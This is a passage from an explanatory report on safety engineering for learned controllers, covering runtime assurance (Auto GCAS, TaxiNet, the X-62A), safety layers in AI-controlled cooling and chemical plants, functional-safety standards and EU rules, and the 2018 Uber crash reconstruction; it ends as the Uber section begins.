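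For language models, the disturbances can be words. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) used adaptive stress testing on language models that plan a machine's actions, varying the models' observations and the wording of their prompts. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tree search for failures of language models in general. The search divides its tests between new topics and close variations on failures it has already found, and favours areas where failures keep recurring.

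Even if a language model often fails in one area, users may rarely encounter the failure. To estimate how likely they are to encounter it, testers need to know how often people ask such questions or word them that way. Lee and colleagues could take the probability of a turn or a climb from radar records, but the probability of a particular wording is much harder to estimate. Without it, developers can still find a language model's failures by searching, but they cannot tell which is most likely.

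## Automatic ground-collision avoidance: a simple override around a complex controller

Testers will never find every failure of a complex controller, so engineers also build overrides that respond to a danger, whatever caused it. The F-16 fighter has had one since 2014, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and gives control back to the pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning. But the same arrangement works if the complex controller is a neural network instead of a pilot.

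### How Auto GCAS works

Automatic ground-collision avoidance prevents "controlled flight into terrain". Lyons, Ho and colleagues describe this as an accident in which a properly working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it. The pilot may be disoriented, or unconscious from the g-forces of a hard turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such accidents. Engineers had already put six warning systems on the aircraft, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and the systems often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

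Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by the NASA manager of the test project, sets out how Auto GCAS works:

1. It takes the aircraft's position from the navigation system and scans a stored terrain map ahead. For each distance it keeps only the highest point, which gives a simple side view of the ground.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb. The prediction allows for the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust.
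3. If that path clears the terrain by a set margin, it does nothing.
4. At the last moment when the path still clears, it orders the recovery, and an autopilot briefly takes over.

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's escape path rather than its current path, so a steep dive at high altitude does not trigger a recovery. The pilot can stop a recovery at any time, according to Airforce Technology's *F-16 aircraft*. The system needs no extra sensors, but it therefore cannot avoid an obstacle missing from the map.

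### Late action and needless action

A simplified example shows how hard it is to choose the last moment. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second. In a 5-g pull the wings produce five times the aircraft's weight, and gravity cancels one of the five, which leaves a net upward acceleration of about 4 g, or 39 m/s². The height lost before the aircraft stops descending is

v² / 2a = 150² / (2 × 39) ≈ 290 m

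This takes just under four seconds. If the pull starts one second late, the aircraft first falls another 150 metres, so it needs 440 metres in all. For three possible trigger heights, the aircraft would clear flat ground by these distances:

| Trigger height | Pull starts at once | Pull starts one second late |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 10 m | Hits the ground |
| 450 m | 160 m | 10 m |
| 600 m | 310 m | 160 m |

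Suppose a pilot who is fully in control plans to level out 100 metres above the ground, which means starting to pull up at 390 metres. A system triggered at 450 metres would take over before then, although nothing was wrong. A system triggered at 300 metres would not interrupt this pilot, but an unconscious pilot would die if the recovery started a second late. Raising the trigger height to allow for delays and errors takes the same amount of usable height away from competent pilots.

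A fixed trigger height would be wrong at most speeds. At 75 metres per second the aircraft stops descending within about 70 metres, a quarter of the distance. Auto GCAS recalculates the recovery during flight, which avoids many needless activations without delaying necessary ones. The margin then only has to cover prediction errors, so a better prediction allows a smaller margin. The U.S. Air Force's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers later adjusted the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers to protect pilots in more situations and reduce needless activations. The designers of ACAS X faced the same trade-off when they set the penalty for an alert.

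### Three requirements, in order

Skoog lists the design requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system should manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain that this will not make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that preventing ground collisions comes last because pilots who get needless "flyups" may switch the system off. A needless pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot who was flying safely. Auto GCAS therefore does nothing when it is unclear whether the danger is real or whether a recovery would help.

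The 2009 test plan covered all three. For the first, engineers would measure how much the navigation system, the terrain map and the autopilot each added to the total error, and check that recoveries stayed within what a pilot's body can withstand. They would also rerun tests of the F-16's existing systems in case the new software had broken something.

The test plan had three rounds of flights to check for needless activations: structured tests, then freer flying, then an operational assessment. On the last test flight, the crew flew low over Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to see whether the system would pull up unnecessarily, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing*.

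To test the third requirement, the crew would dive at a mountain. The plan included dives of up to 90 degrees, speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, and both upright and inverted flight. The testers measured danger by the available reaction time, which is how long a recovery could be delayed past its normal start without the aircraft hitting the ground. They would simulate every run first, then start with at least four seconds of reaction time and reduce it to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. If Auto GCAS failed to act on the last of these runs, the crew would have 1.5 seconds to start a recovery themselves, during which the aircraft would lose 225 metres of height at the speed in the example. Staff in a control room watched altitude, dive angle and speed, and could call an abort at any point before the recovery.

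The project carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in 2010. A research F-16 had already made over 2,500 during 22 years of development, and the system saved that aircraft from a real crash in 1995.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives* describes two cases in which the pilot had lost consciousness and the system acted, at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to complete the recovery. These saves are better evidence than staged dives because nobody chose the conditions, but they don't show how often the system pulls up needlessly. The laboratory separately estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions.

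### Runtime assurance

The general method is called runtime assurance. A simple, checked monitor takes over from a complex controller before the system crosses a limit. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known form of this method, the Simplex architecture. Each part of the architecture needs a different kind of proof.

| Part | In Auto GCAS | What engineers must prove |
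|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | The pilot | That its commands cannot bypass the switch |
| Monitor | The comparison of recovery path and terrain | That it triggers while recovery is still possible, allowing for delays and sensor errors |
| Switch | The handover to the autopilot | That it works in time, and gives control back only when this is safe |
| Simple backup | The roll and 5-g pull | That it keeps the system safe from any state in which the monitor may trigger |

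Auto GCAS is a deliberate exception to the first of these rules, since the pilot can stop a recovery. Designers would be unlikely to give a neural network the same power.

Nobody has to prove the complex controller safe, because the backup takes over while it can still keep the system safe. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from there, would keep the system safe from then on. The monitor checks, say, ten times a second, and lets the complex controller continue only if every state that controller could reach before the next check is also recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Since the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays in recoverable states until the backup takes over. The system is therefore never in an unsafe state, whatever the complex controller commands and however it was designed or trained.

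Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, turn this into a number that a computer can calculate during flight. Let h(x) be the margin in state x, such as the height above a minimum altitude, so that a negative h means the aircraft has broken the limit. Let φ(t, x) be the state that the backup would reach from x after t seconds. The recoverable margin is

min { h_b(φ(T, x)), the smallest h(φ(t, x)) for t between 0 and T }

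The first term is at least zero only if, after T seconds, the backup has reached a condition it can hold indefinitely. The second term is the smallest margin during the recovery. If the whole expression is at least zero, the state is recoverable.

Engineers need this workaround because the usual way of approving aircraft software does not work for neural networks. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, they have to show that software meets its requirements and does nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in a network's code can be traced to a requirement, so the usual checks cannot rule out unintended behavior. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers.

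The proof covers safety but not usefulness, since a bad controller inside a perfect safety system would keep triggering the backup and never finish its job. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used small drones to act out a spacecraft inspection. Runtime assurance kept a neural controller safe even though nobody had trained it for safety, and interfered with its task as little as possible.

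### TaxiNet: a neural network on the runway

TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing, uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far an aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline. An ordinary controller uses the estimate to steer. Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, put TaxiNet inside a runtime assurance system that had to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it unnecessarily.

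Three monitors estimated the aircraft's position without using the network. The preferred one used GPS. If GPS was missing or less accurate, a conventional vision program looked for the centreline, and if both were unavailable, the system estimated the position from acceleration. The system then commanded normal speed, slow or halt, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover from a bad estimate, which avoids some needless halts. The software that chose between the monitors and issued these commands came from formal specifications and was proved to match them.

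To test the system, the engineers deliberately trained bad networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. But Cofer shows individual runs and no success rate, and the engineers had planned the faults.

Torfah and colleagues took the riskier approach of learning the monitor itself from data. They ran 500 simulations in which TaxiNet had to bring the aircraft within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and keep it there. They used the results to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict when the network would fail. The first version used the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It mostly raised alerts on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make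 errors.

With this monitor in place, the aircraft still often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor had no information about skid marks. The researchers added this information, and the new version switched to the backup after ten time steps on a marked stretch and back to TaxiNet afterwards. They also adjusted the training to reduce missed dangers, accepting more false alarms.

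Like a learned controller, a learned monitor can fail in conditions that its data did not cover. It also may not work with another version of the network. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that brightly lit runway markings could make a TaxiNet controller fail, while the aircraft's evening shadow made little difference.

### The X-62A: a neural network in a fighter

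The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. According to the aviation publication The Air Current, the aircraft's system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged when it began flying the aircraft with AI in late 2022 with the defence research agency DARPA.

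The AI had learned dogfighting in billions of simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the team added one before the real dogfights. In September 2023 the AI flew against a human pilot in another F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*), and the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights.

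That is weak evidence about the AI itself. By the rule of three, a clean record over the programme's 21 test flights only shows that the failure rate is probably below about one in seven. The team also changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same system. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, based his confidence on the safety trips instead. He told The Air Current that the AI was "completely unproven", but that every test was no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

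A safety trip takes the controls away abruptly, which makes it hard to fly close to a limit. Singletary and colleagues tested a smoother method, Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. It mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

Here λ is close to 0 when the recoverable margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin falls to zero. In 14 tests over five flights, Guardrails kept the aircraft within altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace while a pilot tried to cross those boundaries. The pilot was human, so the tests do not show how Guardrails handles an AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation of the X-62A that put a related system around a neural controller.

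All 14 tests counted as successes, but they also revealed problems. The aircraft exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model. When the pilot kept pushing towards the minimum altitude, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Guardrails also began to act fairly far above that altitude. Giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce the bobbing but give the pilot less, the same trade-off as in Auto GCAS. In some tests the aircraft lost speed quickly, and Guardrails had no limit to prevent this.

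AI flights on the X-62A have since become more ambitious. In April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft, with 27 intercepts in eight flights (DefenseScoop, *Air Force Test Pilot School*). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) reports that the Test Pilot School also tested stronger safety rules to keep AI agents within limits set by the user. Safety pilots still fly on board, including in tests of AI that evades missiles (The Aviationist, *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*, 2026).

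### When the method does not fit

Runtime assurance needs a boundary that instruments can measure, such as height above the ground. Whether a camera image will confuse a network is hard to measure. In that case, designers can monitor the conditions in which the network tends to fail, as Torfah and colleagues did, but this gives statistical assurance, not proof. Cofer also asks whether the monitor and backup will always be simpler to verify than the network. If they are not, the method only moves the verification problem from the network to the monitor and backup.

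The monitor also needs reliable sensors. *GUARDIAN* (2026) simulates an attacker who slightly alters the camera images in a TaxiNet-style task. The controller is safe from most starting positions in normal conditions, but the altered images can make it steer the aircraft out of its safe area. A monitor using the same images could be wrong at the same time, which would be a common-cause failure. One remedy is to use independent sensors, as Cofer did. Another is to design a filter that accounts for the attack, as *GUARDIAN* does.

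If no sensor is reliable, the right response depends on who or what is in control. Auto GCAS can do nothing when in doubt because a pilot is usually flying the aircraft competently. For a system run by an untrusted network, the safer default is usually to stop, because doing nothing would leave the network in control.

Stopping only helps if it is safe to stop. Even an aircraft halted on a runway may be in the path of another that is about to land. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so the backup in Guardrails is a level 180-degree turn, which does not yet account for other aircraft. A fallback can itself cause injury, as one did in the 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash. When no safe state is nearby, designers can restrict the system to conditions from which it can reach one, for example by limiting a vehicle's speed so that it can always stop within the distance it can see. They can also hand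 control to a person, as the safety trips do, but that person has to be ready. Torfah and colleagues' backup was a simple program that stood in for a human driver, so their result assumes that someone is always ready to take over.

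## Data-centre cooling and a chemical plant: protecting property and the environment

In a data centre or chemical plant, the worst credible case is often wrecked equipment or a release of chemicals, and it may take hours to develop. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have used AI to cool data centres and two other sites. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR used a learned controller to run a distillation column for 35 days. Engineers use established methods to find the hazards in such plants.

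### Three ways to look for hazards

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how a chiller plant works. Pumps send cold water around a building, where it absorbs heat from the air. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. If the cold water stops flowing in a data centre, the servers can overheat and shut down or break.

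In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant one flow at a time and applies a fixed list of guide words to each. For the cold water, the results might look like this:

| Guide word | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| More | The controller runs every pump | Wasted energy, strain on the pipes |
| Less | The controller runs one pump to save energy | Warm rooms, or water freezing inside a chiller and bursting its tubes |
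| None | A power cut or a closed valve | Servers overheat |
| Reverse | A pump stops and its non-return valve sticks open | Warm water mixes with the cold supply |

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each part of a system can fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. For example, a temperature sensor may stick at 44°F, so the controller keeps receiving a cold reading while the water warms up. The method is thorough about failures of single parts but weak on hazards that arise when nothing is broken.

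System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, looks for those. It takes each command a controller can give and asks when the command would be unsafe. Take the command to switch off a chiller:

- The controller doesn't give it, although the chiller is freezing up.
- The controller gives it when the other chillers cannot carry the load.
- The controller gives it too early, before another chiller has started.
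- The controller keeps the chiller off for too long.

The analysts then ask what could lead the controller to do this, such as a forecast that missed the afternoon heat. STPA suits learned controllers well because they can give a bad command even when every part works. But like the other two methods, it finds only the problems that the analysts can think of.

### Google's data centres

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how Google gave AI direct control of its data-centre cooling. A 2016 system had only recommended settings, and operators found that applying them took too much effort. The new system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and picks the action that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints.

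Google put eight safety mechanisms around the AI that controls its data-centre cooling. Before a command takes effect, the AI discards low-confidence actions, and the cloud system and the data centre's own control system each check the command against a list of constraints. While the AI is in control, software monitors the constraints and the connection between the cloud and the cooling plant. If the AI breaks a constraint, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. The ordinary rule-based controls remain as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

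The second check is useful if the cloud sends a faulty command. It does not help with a hazard that both lists leave out.

Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it might have, giving up some energy savings for safety. Savings still grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao say that the system was operating safely, but they don't report how often any of the eight mechanisms had to act, or whether anyone staged failures to test them. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but a safe record within the narrow range would be little evidence that the wider range was safe.

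### Two sites outside Google

Luo and colleagues give far more detail. With the building-controls company Trane, they tested a similar controller, BCOOLER, on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would show afterwards. The controller can always obey a limit on its own settings, but it can only predict whether the water will stay below 45°F. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

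1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the constraints on actions.
2. Have ten neural networks predict the energy use and the constrained sensor readings over the next 15 minutes.
3. Discard every combination for which μ + σ > u, where μ is the networks' average prediction for a reading, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and u is the limit.
4. Choose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks.

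Suppose the limit is 45°F and the networks predict 44.5°F on average. If σ is 0.3, the mean plus σ is 44.8°F and the controller keeps the combination. If σ is 0.8, the sum is 45.3°F and the controller discards it. The margin grows when the networks disagree, but if all ten make the same mistake, σ is close to zero and there is almost no margin.

In 5% of cases, about 14 times a day, the controller instead tried a promising combination whose predicted results were uncertain, in order to learn from it. These experiments ran on the real plant, but only with combinations that had passed the filter.

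The fallback was Trane's rule-based controller, which normally runs the plant. It took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Trane and the researchers could also switch BCOOLER off, and a person at Trane had to switch it back on. The building's own control system checked each command for safety and could change it.

At each site, BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months, and the researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. Both controllers sometimes broke the sensor constraints, but they met them about equally often.

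This is a fair way to compare energy use, but not a worst-case test. Much of the trials took place in spring-like or autumn-like weather, and BCOOLER's advantage was smallest when the weather was hot and the load high, which is also when a cooling failure would do the most damage. The researchers left out the two hours after each change of controller so that one would not affect the other's results. This makes sense for measuring energy, but it excludes the handover period, when a fallback can cause trouble.

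The early networks often ignored the controller's settings when predicting energy use. They had been trained on records of the rule-based controller, which nearly always made the same choices, so they could predict energy use well from the weather and load alone. Such a network is useless as a safety filter because it predicts the same water temperature whatever the controller does. The researchers found this problem, which an ordinary accuracy score did not reveal, by changing one setting at a time, for example raising a chiller's temperature by half a degree, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. The combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new version.

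Some constraints also contradicted each other, leaving no permitted action. The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Another rule barred a chiller from switching on or off more than once in two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The researchers therefore used fixed rules, instead of the networks, to decide when to switch chillers on or off.

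The public evidence has not grown much since. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. The survey also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from the results of its own actions. This distinction matters little for safety, since both systems choose actions using learned predictions.

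### Layers of protection

Plant engineers estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the failure rates of successive protections. Suppose a plant's controller loses control of the temperature 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An alarm then sounds, and the operators fail to respond correctly 1 time in 10. If they fail, an automatic trip shuts the plant down, but 1 time in 100 it does not work. The accident rate is

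0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000 a year.

This is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip both rely on one temperature sensor that fails 2 times in 100, and the figures above left the sensor out. When it has failed, neither layer works, so the accident rate is at least

0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

or 1 in 500 a year, twenty times higher. Buying a better trip would not help, but a second, independent sensor would.

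Luo and colleagues report a case in which a learned controller made a shared sensor more important. The main cold-water sensor had a limit of 45°F. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, so BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45°F. The researchers count this as a success because the controller corrected for a badly calibrated sensor. But the correction is right only if the main sensor is the accurate one. If the main sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is at 47°F, and a check that uses the same sensor will not detect the error. Running close to a limit saves energy but leaves little room for such errors.

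The standard IEC 61508 sorts automatic protections into four safety integrity levels. For protections that seldom have to act, the levels are:

| Safety integrity level | How often the protection fails when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The trip in the example is on the border between levels 1 and 2. Real emergencies come once a decade, too rarely to measure how often the trip would fail, so engineers calculate this from the known failure rates of parts and how often they are tested. If a shut-off valve sticks once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months. The valve is therefore stuck about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 100. Testing it twice a year halves that.

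The calculation works for valves, which wear out at random. It does not work for design mistakes, which are present from the first day and cause a failure every time the wrong conditions arise, so the standard also prescribes how to develop software. Nearly all of a neural network's mistakes are of this second kind.

### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. At JSR's plant in Yokkaichi, one column separated butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Butadiene is highly flammable and can cause cancer. Too much heat in such a column can raise the pressure until a relief valve opens, and in the worst credible case the gas escapes and catches fire.

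The companies wanted to solve a more ordinary problem. According to Yokogawa, changes in the liquid level lowered the quality of the product, and using too much steam wasted energy. Two valves controlled the heat, but changes in the weather disturbed the column so much that the existing automatic controls could not fully manage it, so operators had to set the valves by hand.

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning controller, in 2018. It learns by trial and error, which would be dangerous on a column full of butadiene, so the engineers trained it on a simulator of the plant. JPT reports that Yokogawa tried the method on a training system in 2019 and on a simulated whole plant in April 2020. The live run lasted from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

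The controller had to keep the liquid at a suitable level and the product up to standard while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *Yokogawa, JSR run chemical plant with AI for 35 days* reports that it did so with stable quality, a high yield and lower energy use. The obvious fallback was to return the two valves to the operators, but one aim of the trial was to reduce their workload, and people who seldom set the valves will get out of practice.

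The 840-hour run was too short to confirm that this kind of AI can be used safely in a real plant, although Yokogawa (2022) announced that it had done so. Even if the controller never lost control in those 35 days, the rule of three only excludes rates above about 31 losses of control a year. To show a rate below the 0.1 a year in the example, the column would have to run for 30 years without one.

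Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had officially adopted the controller after it had run the column for almost a year. This is better evidence than the first run, mainly because that run took place entirely in winter and the column was hard to control because of the weather. But by the rule of three, a year without failures only rules out failure rates above about three a year. The safety of the column therefore depends mostly on the protections around the controller.

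### What AI may do in a safety function

A safety function is meant to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. The main guidance on using AI for this is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Some safety standards forbid AI, but TR 5469 suggests classifying it by how the plant uses it and how well engineers can check it.

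| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and able to make decisions | A network that decides when to shut down a column |
| A2 | In the safety system, but makes no decisions | A network that diagnoses a worn trip valve |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that helps to design the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the trip has to act |
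| D | Outside, and kept separate so that it has no effect | An energy-saving program in an isolated computer |

AI technology is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards. It is in Class II if they need extra methods, and in Class III if no known methods are enough. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III.

According to the report, there is no known adequate way to use Class III technology at levels A1 to C. The report allows Class II technology at these levels with additional requirements, so an AI may in principle decide when to shut down a plant, but only if its developers can show that it has the necessary safety properties. It also requires AI at these levels to finish learning before deployment. At level D, any class is acceptable and learning can continue after deployment, because conventional protections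 provide the safety.

BCOOLER seems closest to level C, since a bad cooling controller makes the trips act more often. In the earlier example, a controller that lost control once a year instead of once a decade would raise the accident rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, with the alarm and trip unchanged. But BCOOLER retrained every day, which the classification permits only at level D. To use it under this scheme, engineers would have to stop the daily learning or show that the controller cannot affect the safety functions. The report sets this limit because a system that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. It also warns that learning from more and more data about normal conditions can make a model overlook rare but critical ones.

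TR 5469 provides information and sets no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The British standards body BSI describes the successor's scope as much the same as TR 5469's, with some material on how security threats can affect safety. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

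### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's binding Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, a date that EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, still gave in August 2026 in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's summary lists six categories that need an assessment by an outside body. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Another, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, is machinery that contains such systems.

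A person detector that keeps learning after it leaves the factory would clearly need an outside assessment. The wording is less clear about a network that stops learning before sale. A controller that only saves energy would probably not be covered, because it performs no safety function.

The EU changed the rules for machinery in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Machinery had also been subject to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Omnibus removes those requirements for machinery and requires the European Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

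Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years. Its example is a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, with no record to show why. The objection is weaker than it looks because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028. The machinery rules on outside assessment and general safety still start in 2027. But there will be a real gap in protection if the Commission finishes late or the new requirements are weaker than the old ones.

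### Little evidence on environmental harm

There is very little public evidence about how well such protections prevent environmental harm. Google and Trane measured energy use, and Luo and colleagues also counted broken constraints. The results reported for the distillation column cover quality, yield and energy. Lower energy use reduces carbon emissions, but it is not a measure of how likely a leak is. It would be more useful to compare how often alarms, trips and relief valves activate in the same plant with and without the AI in control. Operators could collect this data without waiting for an accident.

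The law gives them only a limited reason to do so. TR 5469 counts damage to the environment as harm, but the Omnibus defines a safety component by the danger to "health and safety of persons or property". A component whose failure would pollute a river without endangering people or property may therefore fall outside the definition.

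## The 2018 Uber crash: safety, robustness and ethical tests of one system

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The reconstruction is detailed enough for us to work out what robustness, safety and ethical tests of the car would each have found.

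### The last 5.6 seconds

The road was dry and had street lighting, and the nearest crossing was 380 feet away. The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where the object would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
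|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
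| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the woman. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

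### How the software lost her path

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk across the road. It based its predictions on an object's likely goal and past positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane aimed to follow that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no set goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, but it could use the person's movement to predict that they would cross if the label stayed the same, because it discarded an object's past positions whenever the label changed.

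Suppose someone walks towards the car's lane at 1.4 metres per second, and the lane begins six metres from where she started. The software records her at 0, 1.4 and 2.8 metres, one second apart. It can use those positions to predict that in three more seconds she will be at 7 metres, in front of the car. But if her label changes at the third reading, the software has only one position and no speed, so it predicts that she will stay at 2.8 metres. If the label then settles on "bicycle", it predicts that she will ride along the road. In both cases, the software predicts no collision until she is almost in the car's lane, so the car does not brake before then.

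A wrong label would have mattered much less if the software had kept the pedestrian's past positions. Uber made that change after the crash and also added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised her at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed this failure, but weaker evidence that the software would handle other crossings, because the engineers knew which case it had to pass.

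### Three protections that did not work

Uber's software, Volvo's own emergency braking and the operator could each have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

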